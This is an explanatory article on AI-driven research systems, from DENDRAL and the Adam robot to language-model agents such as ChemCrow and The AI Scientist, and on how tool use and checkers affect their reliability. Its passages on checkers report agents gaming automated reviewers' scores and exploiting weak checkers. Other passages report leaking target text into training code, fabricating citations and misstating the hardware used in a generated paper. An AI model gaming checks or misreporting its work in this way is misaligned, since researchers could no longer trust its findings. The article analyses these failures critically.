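# Automated scientists built from language models, tools and experiments

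## What is an automated scientist, and what is it made of?

An automated scientist is a computer system that carries out several steps of a research project and uses what it finds at one step to choose the next. Most current ones connect a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to literature search, software that runs code and sometimes laboratory instruments. Programs that form scientific hypotheses are older than these models and date from the 1960s. By 2009, a robot in Wales had tested its own hypotheses about yeast. Names for these systems vary ("AI scientist", "robot scientist", "research agent"), and so do definitions. *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of the field by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), distinguishes them by feedback, in which newly generated evidence informs the next research decision, whereas earlier software analysed an existing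 dataset or automated one isolated task.

### One run and its parts

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had an automated scientist study double perovskites, crystals in which two different metals share one set of positions. The metals can alternate in every direction, as sodium and chlorine do in table salt. They can also form layers or columns, or mix at random. The system was asked which arrangement has the lowest energy in a simulation of each compound, and why. The simulation was a machine-learned potential, a fast program that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms.

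After a single prompt, the system worked without human input. It could query a materials database, write and run its own analysis scripts and start simulations. It wrote down a hypothesis, computed energies to test it and then updated the hypothesis's probability. One candidate explanation from textbooks, which concerned the way electrons in some metals distort the crystal around them, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The system refined it into a hypothesis about how the two metals share and exchange electrons, which fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis was that a difference in size and bonding can produce the table-salt pattern even when the metals' charges match. Its probability rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. The run ended with a written report and a general rule that charge difference matters most, size and bonding have a smaller effect, and a few compounds are exceptions. The system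 gave this rule a probability of 0.96. It had tested the rule by using it to make predictions about compounds it had not yet examined. These results concern the simulation, and Takahara and Mizoguchi did not check whether real crystals follow the rule.

The central component of the run was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A language model is a neural network that its developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. The model inside a larger system is called that system's base model. On its own it only produces text. Everything else happens through tool calls, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, outside software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. For example, in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which deals with aerospace control problems, the format requires the model to supply several things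 before an experiment starts: a hypothesis, the settings to change, the mechanism it expects, a comparison with the best earlier run and a number that will count as failure.

Automated scientists can search the literature through tool calls. The example system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes a question about how to train language models, searches for relevant papers through services such as Semantic Scholar, then writes a hypothesis and a training script with proper controls. Other systems search very little. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), a system that rewrote Python programs for finding patterns in DNA averaged between 3 and 14 outside searches per run, about 1% of its tool calls. It spent nearly all the rest of its effort on the programs and their results.

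An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the outcome and choosing again. The scaffold is the software around the base model, made up of the prompts, the routing of tool calls, the memory and any division of work among several agents. Scaffolds vary widely. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) splits a study among agents that plan experiments, evaluate the output and outline the paper. Another agent steps in after a failure to change the idea, change the hypotheses or ask a separate model for advice. *The Little Scientist* uses a single agent and has it fill in a worksheet after each experiment to compare its prediction with the result, because asking for this comparison in the prompt had not been enough.

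An automated scientist also needs a checker to decide whether a result counts. The checker may be a program that verifies proofs, a test suite, a physical measurement, a person or another model. In the perovskite run it was rather weak. Under the scaffold's rules, a hypothesis could not be marked "supported" below a probability of 0.8 or "refuted" above 0.2, but the agent itself chose the probabilities and certified that each calculation was sound. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this is the next thing to fix, and they suggest programmed checks or an independent auditing agent.

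The trace is the full record of a run: the written reasoning, every tool call and everything the tools returned. Researchers rely on it to learn what an agent did. *Large Discovery Models* (2026), for instance, includes logs of an agent that removed parts of a program one at a time to see which mattered, and repeated unchanged runs to find out how much the score varied by chance. That agent and the perovskite one both worked in a closed loop, meaning the system used the result of one experiment to choose the next without a human deciding.

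### Three kinds of system

The label "AI scientist" covers systems that do very different amounts of the scientific work. Ross King, who led the yeast robot project, tries to classify them in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). His first category is the assistant, which supports particular activities under close human direction. It finds papers, writes code, analyses a dataset or drafts a manuscript, and a person decides what to do with the output.

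King uses the term "agentic scientific system" for a system that plans and carries out a whole computational study. It may generate the idea, search the literature, write and run the code, analyse the results and prepare the report, as The AI Scientist did for machine-learning research in 2024. It does not need to run physical experiments. The perovskite agent is one such system.

Other systems also run physical experiments, including a 2026 yeast laboratory at Chalmers. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories from AI Scientists. A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses experiments within a defined domain, usually to optimise something such as the yield of a reaction, and it can do this well without an explanation of why one recipe works better than another. A laboratory full of robots is not self-driving if the results do not guide the choice of the next experiment.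 King reserves "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms explicit hypotheses, tests them and revises them. His definition allows the experiments to be computational, so an AI Scientist does not need robots. Mistakes in a physical laboratory can be more serious than a false sentence in a report, because a wrong command to an instrument can break equipment, waste scarce material or hurt someone.

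King also proposes a scale of autonomy. At level 0 the software does only what someone explicitly asks. Level 1 covers one bounded task, and level 2 covers several linked tasks with people repeatedly stepping in. At level 3 people fix the question and the set of actions, and the system runs a closed loop within them. The perovskite run is roughly at this level. A level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system would pick important problems and invent new methods without help. The scale measures only human intervention. King argues that capability, generality, reliability and the importance of the results all need separate reporting, because a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work. In his judgement, no existing system has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human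 scientist.

### DENDRAL, Adam and Eve

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules apart and sorts the fragments by mass. The resulting program was DENDRAL. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe its three stages in *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by the program's builders. A planner derives constraints from the spectrum, such as groups of atoms that must be present. A generator lists every structure that the constraints and the rules of chemical bonding allow, each exactly once. A predictor then predicts the spectrum each candidate would produce and rejects candidates that match the measured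 spectrum poorly.

In one sample session with DENDRAL's structure generator, a chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine further facts (no methyl groups, for example) and gets back 47 possible structures. DENDRAL's builders had proved that the method generates every structure that fits the constraints. If a structure is missing from the 47, somebody's constraint excluded it, and a chemist can find that constraint and question it. The chemical knowledge was also kept in a separate file of rules that people could edit without changing the rest of the program. Writing these rules was laborious, and Alan Duffield, an expert in mass spectrometry, worked on them almost daily with Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL team. The methods were limited in practice to molecules of up to about 100 atoms, and DENDRAL could not run experiments.

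King's group added the experiments. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports a system that chose yeast growth experiments to reconstruct a pathway biologists already knew. Its selection method was competitive with human performance, and it cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. King now counts this work as Adam's, but the 2004 robot was a semi-automated forerunner. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) dates Adam's hardware to the end of 2005.

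Adam looked for the genes that encode certain yeast enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Biologists knew that yeast contains these enzymes but not which genes encode them. One of them helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, and biochemists had studied it since the 1950s. The *Supporting Online Material* that Adam's builders published in 2009 gives enough detail to follow this case from start to finish.

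Adam's database held only one gene for the enzyme, from the rat. A search for similar sequences turned up three yeast genes, the closest of which was YER152C. Similar genes often descend from a common ancestor and keep its function, so Adam hypothesized that YER152C encodes the enzyme. The software then used a model of yeast metabolism, written as statements in logic, to deduce which nutrients lie within two reactions of the enzyme. If the hypothesis is right, yeast without YER152C should respond to those nutrients differently from normal yeast. Three of the nutrients, including lysine, were in stock. The robot grew both strains with and without each nutrient, repeated every combination 24 times on a plate of 96 tiny wells, and tracked growth by how cloudy each well became. A statistical analysis found that the two strains' responses differed reliably. Adam's builders followed up by hand,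 with chemical assays of the enzyme and with yeast strains that lacked two of the candidate genes at once, and concluded that YER152C "probably" encodes the enzyme.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses of this kind about 13 enzymes, and Sparkes and colleagues count 12 as confirmed with high confidence. One of the other conclusions is instructive. Adam predicted that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and all 11 nutrients that should have made a difference did so. The evidence looked excellent. But the gene was already known to make part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and that role could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no regulation at all, so its software could not have considered the alternative. (The gene may do both jobs, and the builders left that open.)

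The next robot, Eve, worked on early drug discovery. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve first screens a random part of its chemical library for hits, which are compounds whose measured effect passes a set threshold. It then retests the hits to remove false ones. Finally, it fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and uses it to pick the next 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound that others had investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's version of the enzyme was 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human version. This result came from the screening and retesting modes. Williams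 and colleagues supported the third mode with an economic model, in which choosing compounds this way beat standard screening.

King treats Adam as a precursor of systems that reason about hypotheses and Eve as a precursor of self-driving laboratories. He built both, so he is not a neutral source, but the contrast is useful.

### What changed with language models

Language models widen the range of problems an automated scientist can work on. DENDRAL needed years of interviews with chemists, and Adam needed a logical model of one organism's metabolism. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent, which uses GPT-5.5, studied perovskites without hand-written rules about them. They also used it on two other families of compounds, and in each case it proposed and tested its own explanations. Other agents built on language models work in chemistry, biomedicine and machine learning. King cautions that most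 of them still depend on goals set by people, curated data and established tools, and that they can produce invented references and invalid reasoning along with good ideas.

Using a language model makes the reasoning harder to inspect. In 2010 Sparkes and colleagues listed explicit biases and a full record of reasoning among the advantages of machines like Adam. In the YIL033C case, for example, the builders could identify exactly what was missing from Adam's model. A language model has no such list of rules to consult, because its knowledge is spread through the numerical weights of a network, and its hypotheses appear as free text in a long log. When Takahara and Mizoguchi ran a more conventional planning agent on the same base model, 83% of the research steps they could classify were tests, and in none did the agent explicitly revise how probable a hypothesis was.

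Their remedy was a registry that stores each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and every change in its probability. This makes the record far easier to follow, but a probability of 0.96 is still a number that the language model wrote down, not the result of a deduction. Across the three families of compounds, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it never tested those hypotheses hard enough to overturn them. The registry can't show which explanation is right.

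The two most important questions about these systems are therefore whether a language model joined to search, code and experiments does what none of those parts can do alone, and whether other people can rely on what it finds. We can answer the first with good discoveries, but to judge reliability we also need to count the wrong findings, as Adam's builders tried to do for their 20 yeast hypotheses.

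## Which weaknesses of a language model could tools and experiments repair?

A language model on its own has five weaknesses that matter for research. Its knowledge is limited to its training data. It predicts numbers the same way it predicts words, so its arithmetic is unreliable. It has no access to the particular sample or dataset under study, it can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and it states wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy: the model reasons and plans, and relies on specialised software, laboratory hardware and a stored record of past results for the rest. Several groups have tested parts of this remedy by giving one model the same questions with and without tools.

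### ChemCrow

One of the first such tests was in chemistry. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or convert a systematic chemical name into the structure of the molecule. Ordinary software does both exactly. They connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search, a name converter, a planner for chemical syntheses, safety checks and a robotic laboratory run by IBM, and called the system ChemCrow.

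ChemCrow's prompt lists each tool with a description and the input it takes. The model writes a thought about the task before each tool call and another after reading the output. When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow found the compound DEET, planned a synthesis and sent it to IBM's robotic platform. The platform sometimes rejects a procedure, for example because it contains too little solvent, but ChemCrow could read the error and adjust the procedure until the platform accepted it. It made DEET and three known catalysts this way. A chemist with the same tools could probably have done the same by hand, as Bran and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in 2024.

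They also gave 14 tasks to both ChemCrow and GPT-4 without tools, and four expert chemists graded the answers. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. Quality of reasoning was about equal, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both cases, while the tools improved the facts. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks, such as the synthesis of DEET or paracetamol, where it could reproduce a recipe from its training data.

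Then a second copy of GPT-4 graded the same answers and rated the ones written without tools higher. Those answers were fluent and looked complete, and the grader missed the false chemistry that the experts found. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer. Fourteen tasks is a small test, and GPT-4 is now very old, but using a model to grade answers from a similar model is still a problem.

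### Missing or outdated knowledge

A retrieval tool returns text, such as a web page, a database entry or passages from papers, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt before the model answers. This is a case of in-context learning, in which information in the prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the model no longer has the information once the text leaves the prompt.

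On simple facts the gain is large. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 short questions about events before their training cutoffs. The paper's current version reports runs from August 2026. With up to two web searches per question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6%, GPT-5's from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%. (For the two larger models these totals conflict with the paper's own question-by-question breakdown. It lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, but a score of 75.5% leaves room for only about 192. The GPT-5-mini figures agree much better, so that gain is the safest to rely on.)

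Kale's second set had 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. No model got more than 71.4% of them right, even with search. GPT-5 scored 90.9% when a simple program searched Google and gave it a summary of the top two results, so the answers were not hard to find. Most of the failures came from badly worded queries or poor sources, and few came from misusing the right page after finding it.

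Research questions are harder, because the model has to report what a paper found. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) based its questions on the abstracts of published papers, half of them little cited, and required a citation for every factual claim. An automated judge opened the cited sources and failed a claim if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Search reduced the share of claims that failed from 84.0% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 75.3% to 52.6% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

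Search helped most by reducing wrong references, which fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the source did not support remained common, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2, partly because many papers exist mainly as PDF files and these models could not open a PDF from a link. A better tool could fix that. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its verdicts about support, so the exact levels are uncertain, but errors of that size can't explain a drop of 54 points.

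Retrieval helps only when the model is missing a fact. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested three small commercial models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Web search raised scores by 25.0 percentage points on questions that required looking up an entry in the code, but lowered them by 0.3 points on multiple-choice questions. Search can also cause a model to omit correct information. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of questions about pancreatic cancer, one model described the phases of a clinical trial correctly without search but left them out with it.

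More searching does not guarantee better citations. "Deep research" agents search in many steps and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two such agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

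An agent must also use the tools it has. *K-Bench* (2026) collected real requests from scientists and recorded how different models handled them. GPT-5.6 Sol used the source-checking tool in 34% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 used it in 30%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never used it. Models that verified more also scored higher, though this may partly be because better models are more careful. Some models can't use the tools competently without further training. In *SciLENS* (2026), which has agents combine evidence from many papers, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B did badly even with every tool available, because it often failed to parse what the tools returned or to chain one search to the next. Performance also fell sharply when the developers removed retrieval.

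### Unreliable calculation

With code execution, a model can write a program, have an interpreter run it, and then use the output or fix the program if it returns an error. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the program may still compute the wrong quantity. With specialised software, the model must also choose the right tool. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) points out that many chemistry tools look similar but differ in their assumptions or in what they predict, so choosing among them requires reasoning.

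In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a successor to ChemCrow with 29 tools, including a Python interpreter. They compared it with its base models on a much wider range of problems. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | GPT-4o alone (%) | With 29 tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0 | 78.0 |
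| Propose ingredients for a product | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| High-school and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| College calculation problems | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 |

On the first three tasks, the tools do something the model can hardly do itself, but on the exam questions the model did worse with them. Yu and colleagues had a chemist examine the agent's errors. In the specialised tasks, over 99% of the errors came from the tools, mostly neural networks that predict reactions or properties imperfectly. In the high-school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, typically a small slip in an otherwise sensible solution. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem. Python should have helped most on the calculation problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did improve on them, from 60.7% to 65.9%,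 but GPT-4o did not.

Newer models seem to handle the extra load better. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. The tools included web search and code execution, so we can't tell how much of the 7.9-point gain came from code.

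*AutoformBench* (2026) removed tools one at a time from agents that translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Removing the dedicated search engine for Lean's library did little harm as long as the agent could still search the files directly. An interactive Lean session and the command that compiles a whole project could also partly replace each other. An agent apparently needs some way to look things up and some way to run its code, and the particular tool matters less.

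### The facts of a new case

Search engines and interpreters cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run. ChemCrow's most original result began when a user asked for help finding a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour, with a target wavelength of 369 nanometres. ChemCrow fitted a statistical model to existing data and proposed a molecule. Chemists made it and measured 336 nanometres. The molecule was new and roughly what the user wanted, but the chemists had to make it to learn that the prediction was off by 33 nanometres.

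An agent can read such a measurement in its prompt or add it to the data it uses for its next prediction. In some laboratories, the measurement overrides the prediction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system that makes thin films for electronics. If the system's model predicts that a film will conduct well but the instrument shows otherwise, the system discards the film.

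However, a measurement reveals only what the instrument can detect. A laboratory can misidentify a new crystal if none of its probes responds to the feature that distinguishes it from a similar one. Adam's glutaminase case had a related problem, since a second explanation fitted the same growth data. Experiments are also expensive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Tools and experiments also help only if the model revises its conclusions when a result contradicts them, and separate experiments test whether it does.

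### Limited working memory

A language model works from the text in its prompt, which has a maximum length, and a project that runs for days produces far more text than fits. The usual solution is to keep notes outside the model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed neural networks over many sessions and carried only a research log from one to the next. Another method is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older text with a summary. In the tool-assisted runs on *Humanity's Last Exam*, this happened every 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which let a single attempt run to 3 million tokens.

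Zhou and colleagues expect such records to help an agent refine its strategies and avoid repeating failures. But a log preserves mistakes as well as findings. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later in the same conversation, because the model reads its own earlier text as part of the prompt. If the agent instead relies on a summary that leaves out a failed experiment, it may then run that experiment again.

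### Confident error

Tools can make overconfidence worse. Kale asked the models how confident they were in each answer and compared this with how often they were right. With web search, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models became more accurate, but their confidence rose even more. So an agent can't safely filter its own results by how sure it is, and needs an outside checker.

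A good checker does more than catch mistakes. It can make an unreliable model useful. Suppose each candidate answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 (*p* = 0.01) has about a 99% chance of producing at least one correct, verified answer in 500 tries (*n* = 500). This is the central argument for combining a language model with a checker, and it explains why the combination has done so well in mathematics and programming.

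The argument depends on both assumptions. The tries may not be independent, because the model may keep making the same mistake. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is still 1%, but trying any one problem 500 times is no better than trying it once.

The second assumption matters even more. Suppose the checker still accepts every right answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted candidate is right is

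*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.05 this is about 17%. Out of 500 candidates, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong. The checker accepts all 5 and about 25 of the wrong ones, so only one accepted result in six is correct, even though the checker catches 95% of the errors. The number of tries, *n*, does not affect this share, because further tries add correct and false results in the same proportion.

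A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It then accepts only 5% of the 25 wrong candidates that passed the first check, or about one, and the chance that an accepted candidate is right rises from 17% to about 80%. If the second check accepts half of those 25, the chance rises only to about 29%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 17%.

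When one model both proposes and judges, it tends to make the same errors in both roles. A gap in its knowledge affects both, as happened with ChemCrow's GPT-4 grader. Models also tend to favour their own output. Ding and colleagues describe a further danger in systems that train or select a writer by an automated reviewer's scores. This rewards whatever the reviewer scores highly, such as confident phrasing or a familiar structure, so scores can rise without the work becoming more correct. Using a different model as the judge helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases.

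Searching hard against a weak checker can also increase *f* itself, because an agent that tries many ways to raise its score will find some that exploit the checker's mistakes. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called score gaming.

### A ranking of checkers

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing the check means the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

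| Rank | Check | Typical use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not match the intended claim |
| 2 | Executable tests | Programming, fitting equations to data | A wrong mechanism can give the right output |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Self-driving laboratories | The instrument may miss the relevant feature |
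| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned or indirect score | Automated loops without a direct test | The agent can exploit errors in the score |
| 6 | Human expert | Joint work by people and AI | A persuasive answer can mislead the expert |
| 7 | Agreement among agents, or their logs | Multi-agent systems | The agents may share an error |
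| 8 | A model's own opinion | Automated grading | The model may favour long answers or its own work |

The checks are ordered by how independent they are of the agent and how well they resist manipulation. Human experts therefore rank below a comparison with sources, even though chemists caught errors in the ChemCrow test that the automated grader missed. An expert's review may well reveal more about a result than any automatic check, but an expert can still be easier to fool than a compiler.

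The ranking applies to individual claims, and one system can make claims at several levels. A proof checker can certify that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. An agent that operates a telescope may choose its targets well, which follow-up observations will confirm, and then misinterpret a spectrum with nothing to correct the error. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to trust a system's other claims as much as its best-checked one. The perovskite run carries this risk because a program computed the energies, but the agent judged its own general rule.

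### Choosing the question

All of these repairs operate after someone has decided what to investigate. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) represents an ordinary task for an AI system as *Q* = (*P*, *R*, *G*, *T*, *V*): a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, a set of tools and an evaluator. People normally supply all five. An efficient system may just pursue a badly posed question faster, because more searching within these five will not reveal that the representation lacks an important variable or that the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. If two explanations predict the same value for everything the system can measure, more measurements will not distinguish them.

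Yang and colleagues are developing a system meant to fill this gap and are looking for scientific partners, so they have an interest in the gap being large. Their argument is still sound within limits, and Adam illustrates it. Adam's model of yeast could not represent regulation, so more growth experiments of the same kind would only have strengthened the case for glutaminase. But biologists already knew about the gene's regulatory role, so a literature search could have found it and led to a better question, if the system had chosen to search.

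*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which has models judge the quality of research in scientific papers, provides some evidence on whether tools improve this kind of judgement. Web search on its own barely improved the models' judgement and sometimes made it worse, because the results mixed useful information with distractions. Tools that provide structured data about publications and citations usually helped more, though GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse with them than other models did. Judging a finished paper is easier than choosing what to study, since a question nobody has worked on yet has no citations to look up.

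## How does an agent take a computational study from idea to paper?

In a computational study the experiment is a program, so an agent that can write and run code can in principle do every step, from choosing the question to writing the paper. Most such agents study machine learning, where nearly all experiments run on a computer. For the simplest agents, people choose the question and the agent tries to improve a single number.

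### Improving one number

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. A person writes the instructions in a text file. According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, the agent reads the file, proposes a change (such as a deeper network), edits the training script and runs it. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. skills.sh's *Autoresearch* gives the pace as about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

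Every training run lasts exactly five minutes. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, points out that this makes very different changes comparable. A larger network may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in five minutes.

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. If the average loss is *L* per token (in natural-log units) and a token covers *b* bytes of text on average, the score is

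*L* / (*b* ln 2)

Dividing by bytes matters because the agent may change the vocabulary, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Here is a short run with invented numbers.

| Run | Change | *L* | *b* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 2.80 | 4.0 | 1.010 | – |
| 2 | Two more layers | 2.77 | 4.0 | 0.999 | Keep |
| 3 | Double the learning rate | 2.82 | 4.0 | 1.017 | Revert |
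| 4 | Larger vocabulary | 3.05 | 4.5 | 0.978 | Keep |

Run 4 has the highest loss per token but the best score, because each token covers more text. The agent keeps the extra layers and the larger vocabulary.

The loop keeps every change that improves the score, although two runs of the same script can differ slightly by chance. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that make no difference. Counting the baseline as run 1, run *k* has the best score so far with probability 1/*k*, so the expected number of useless changes it keeps is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. All of them would look like progress in the log. Repeating the promising runs would expose most of them but leave less time for new experiments.

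Researchers call this kind of search hill climbing, because it accepts only steps that go up. It works well when each good change helps on its own. If two edits help only together, the agent will probably revert the first before it tries the second.

### Choosing an idea

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, also chooses what to study and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The template version starts from code that people supply, such as a script that trains a small network on Shakespeare. The later, template-free version writes its own code.

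The user names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of ideas. It prompts a language model with the existing ideas to generate more, which may vary or extend the old ones. In the template version, each idea comes with a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own ratings of how interesting, new and feasible it is. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and discards any idea too close to published work.

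This check covers only the papers the search finds, so it could miss an older paper that describes the same method in different words. A new idea can also be a poor one, and Lu and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

### Searching over experiments

The template version runs up to five experiments in order. If a script crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the script, up to four times. The template-free version builds a tree of experiments instead. Each node is one attempt, with a plan, a script, results, figures and comments on them. A child node is a modified version of its parent.

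To create a node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and the code, and a Python interpreter runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, the system plots the results and shows the plots to GPT-4o. The node is also labelled buggy if GPT-4o finds a missing legend or a misleading plot. A script can pass both checks and still be wrong. In the template version's experiments on language modelling, the code often gave the network the text it was supposed to predict, which produced deceptively good scores.

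The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it tries to improve a non-buggy node, which GPT-4o chooses based on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

Suppose script A crashed, B reached 71% accuracy and C reached 74%. With a repair probability of 0.2, which the team used in some runs, the system tries to fix A about one time in five. The rest of the time it will usually extend C, but GPT-4o may choose B if C's training looks unstable. Autoresearch would build only on C. The tree keeps all three scripts, so the system can go back to B if extending C doesn't improve accuracy.

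The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. An ablation removes or varies one component to see whether it matters. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from that node.

Lu and colleagues show one tree about networks that learn shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. In the first node, the system built a set of coloured digits to test whether slowing the learning of certain weights would help. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added two collections of photographs. The ablations varied details such as the length of the warm-up period. The system can also repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report the average and spread, which helps it detect lucky runs that autoresearch would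 keep.

### Writing and reviewing the paper

The AI Scientist takes notes after each experiment and uses them to fill in a conference paper template. It searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. GPT-4o checks whether the figures match their captions. The template-free version takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper.

Its results can be accurate even when the surrounding text is wrong. In one paper from the template version, the numbers in the main table matched the experiment logs, but the text named a graphics chip that the system had not used. The program also had a subtle error that left part of the input at effectively the same size after a layer meant to enlarge it.

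The last step is an automated review. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. To validate this reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the published decisions of ICLR, another leading conference. As a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected.

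| | Second human committee | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers appeared after o4-mini's training data ended, so it could not have memorised those decisions. On average the automated reviewer is about as accurate as people, as Lu and colleagues conclude, but it is much more lenient. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Out of 100 papers at that rate, the automated reviewer would accept about 27 of the 32 that the conference accepted and 35 of the 68 that it rejected. Only 43% of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference accepted. The figure would be 57% with the human committee's error rates, but this comparison is rough because the two tests used different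 papers.

The human benchmark is also low, because the two committees often disagreed about which papers to accept. The automated reviewer reads the manuscript without the code or logs, so it could not have detected the faulty layer.

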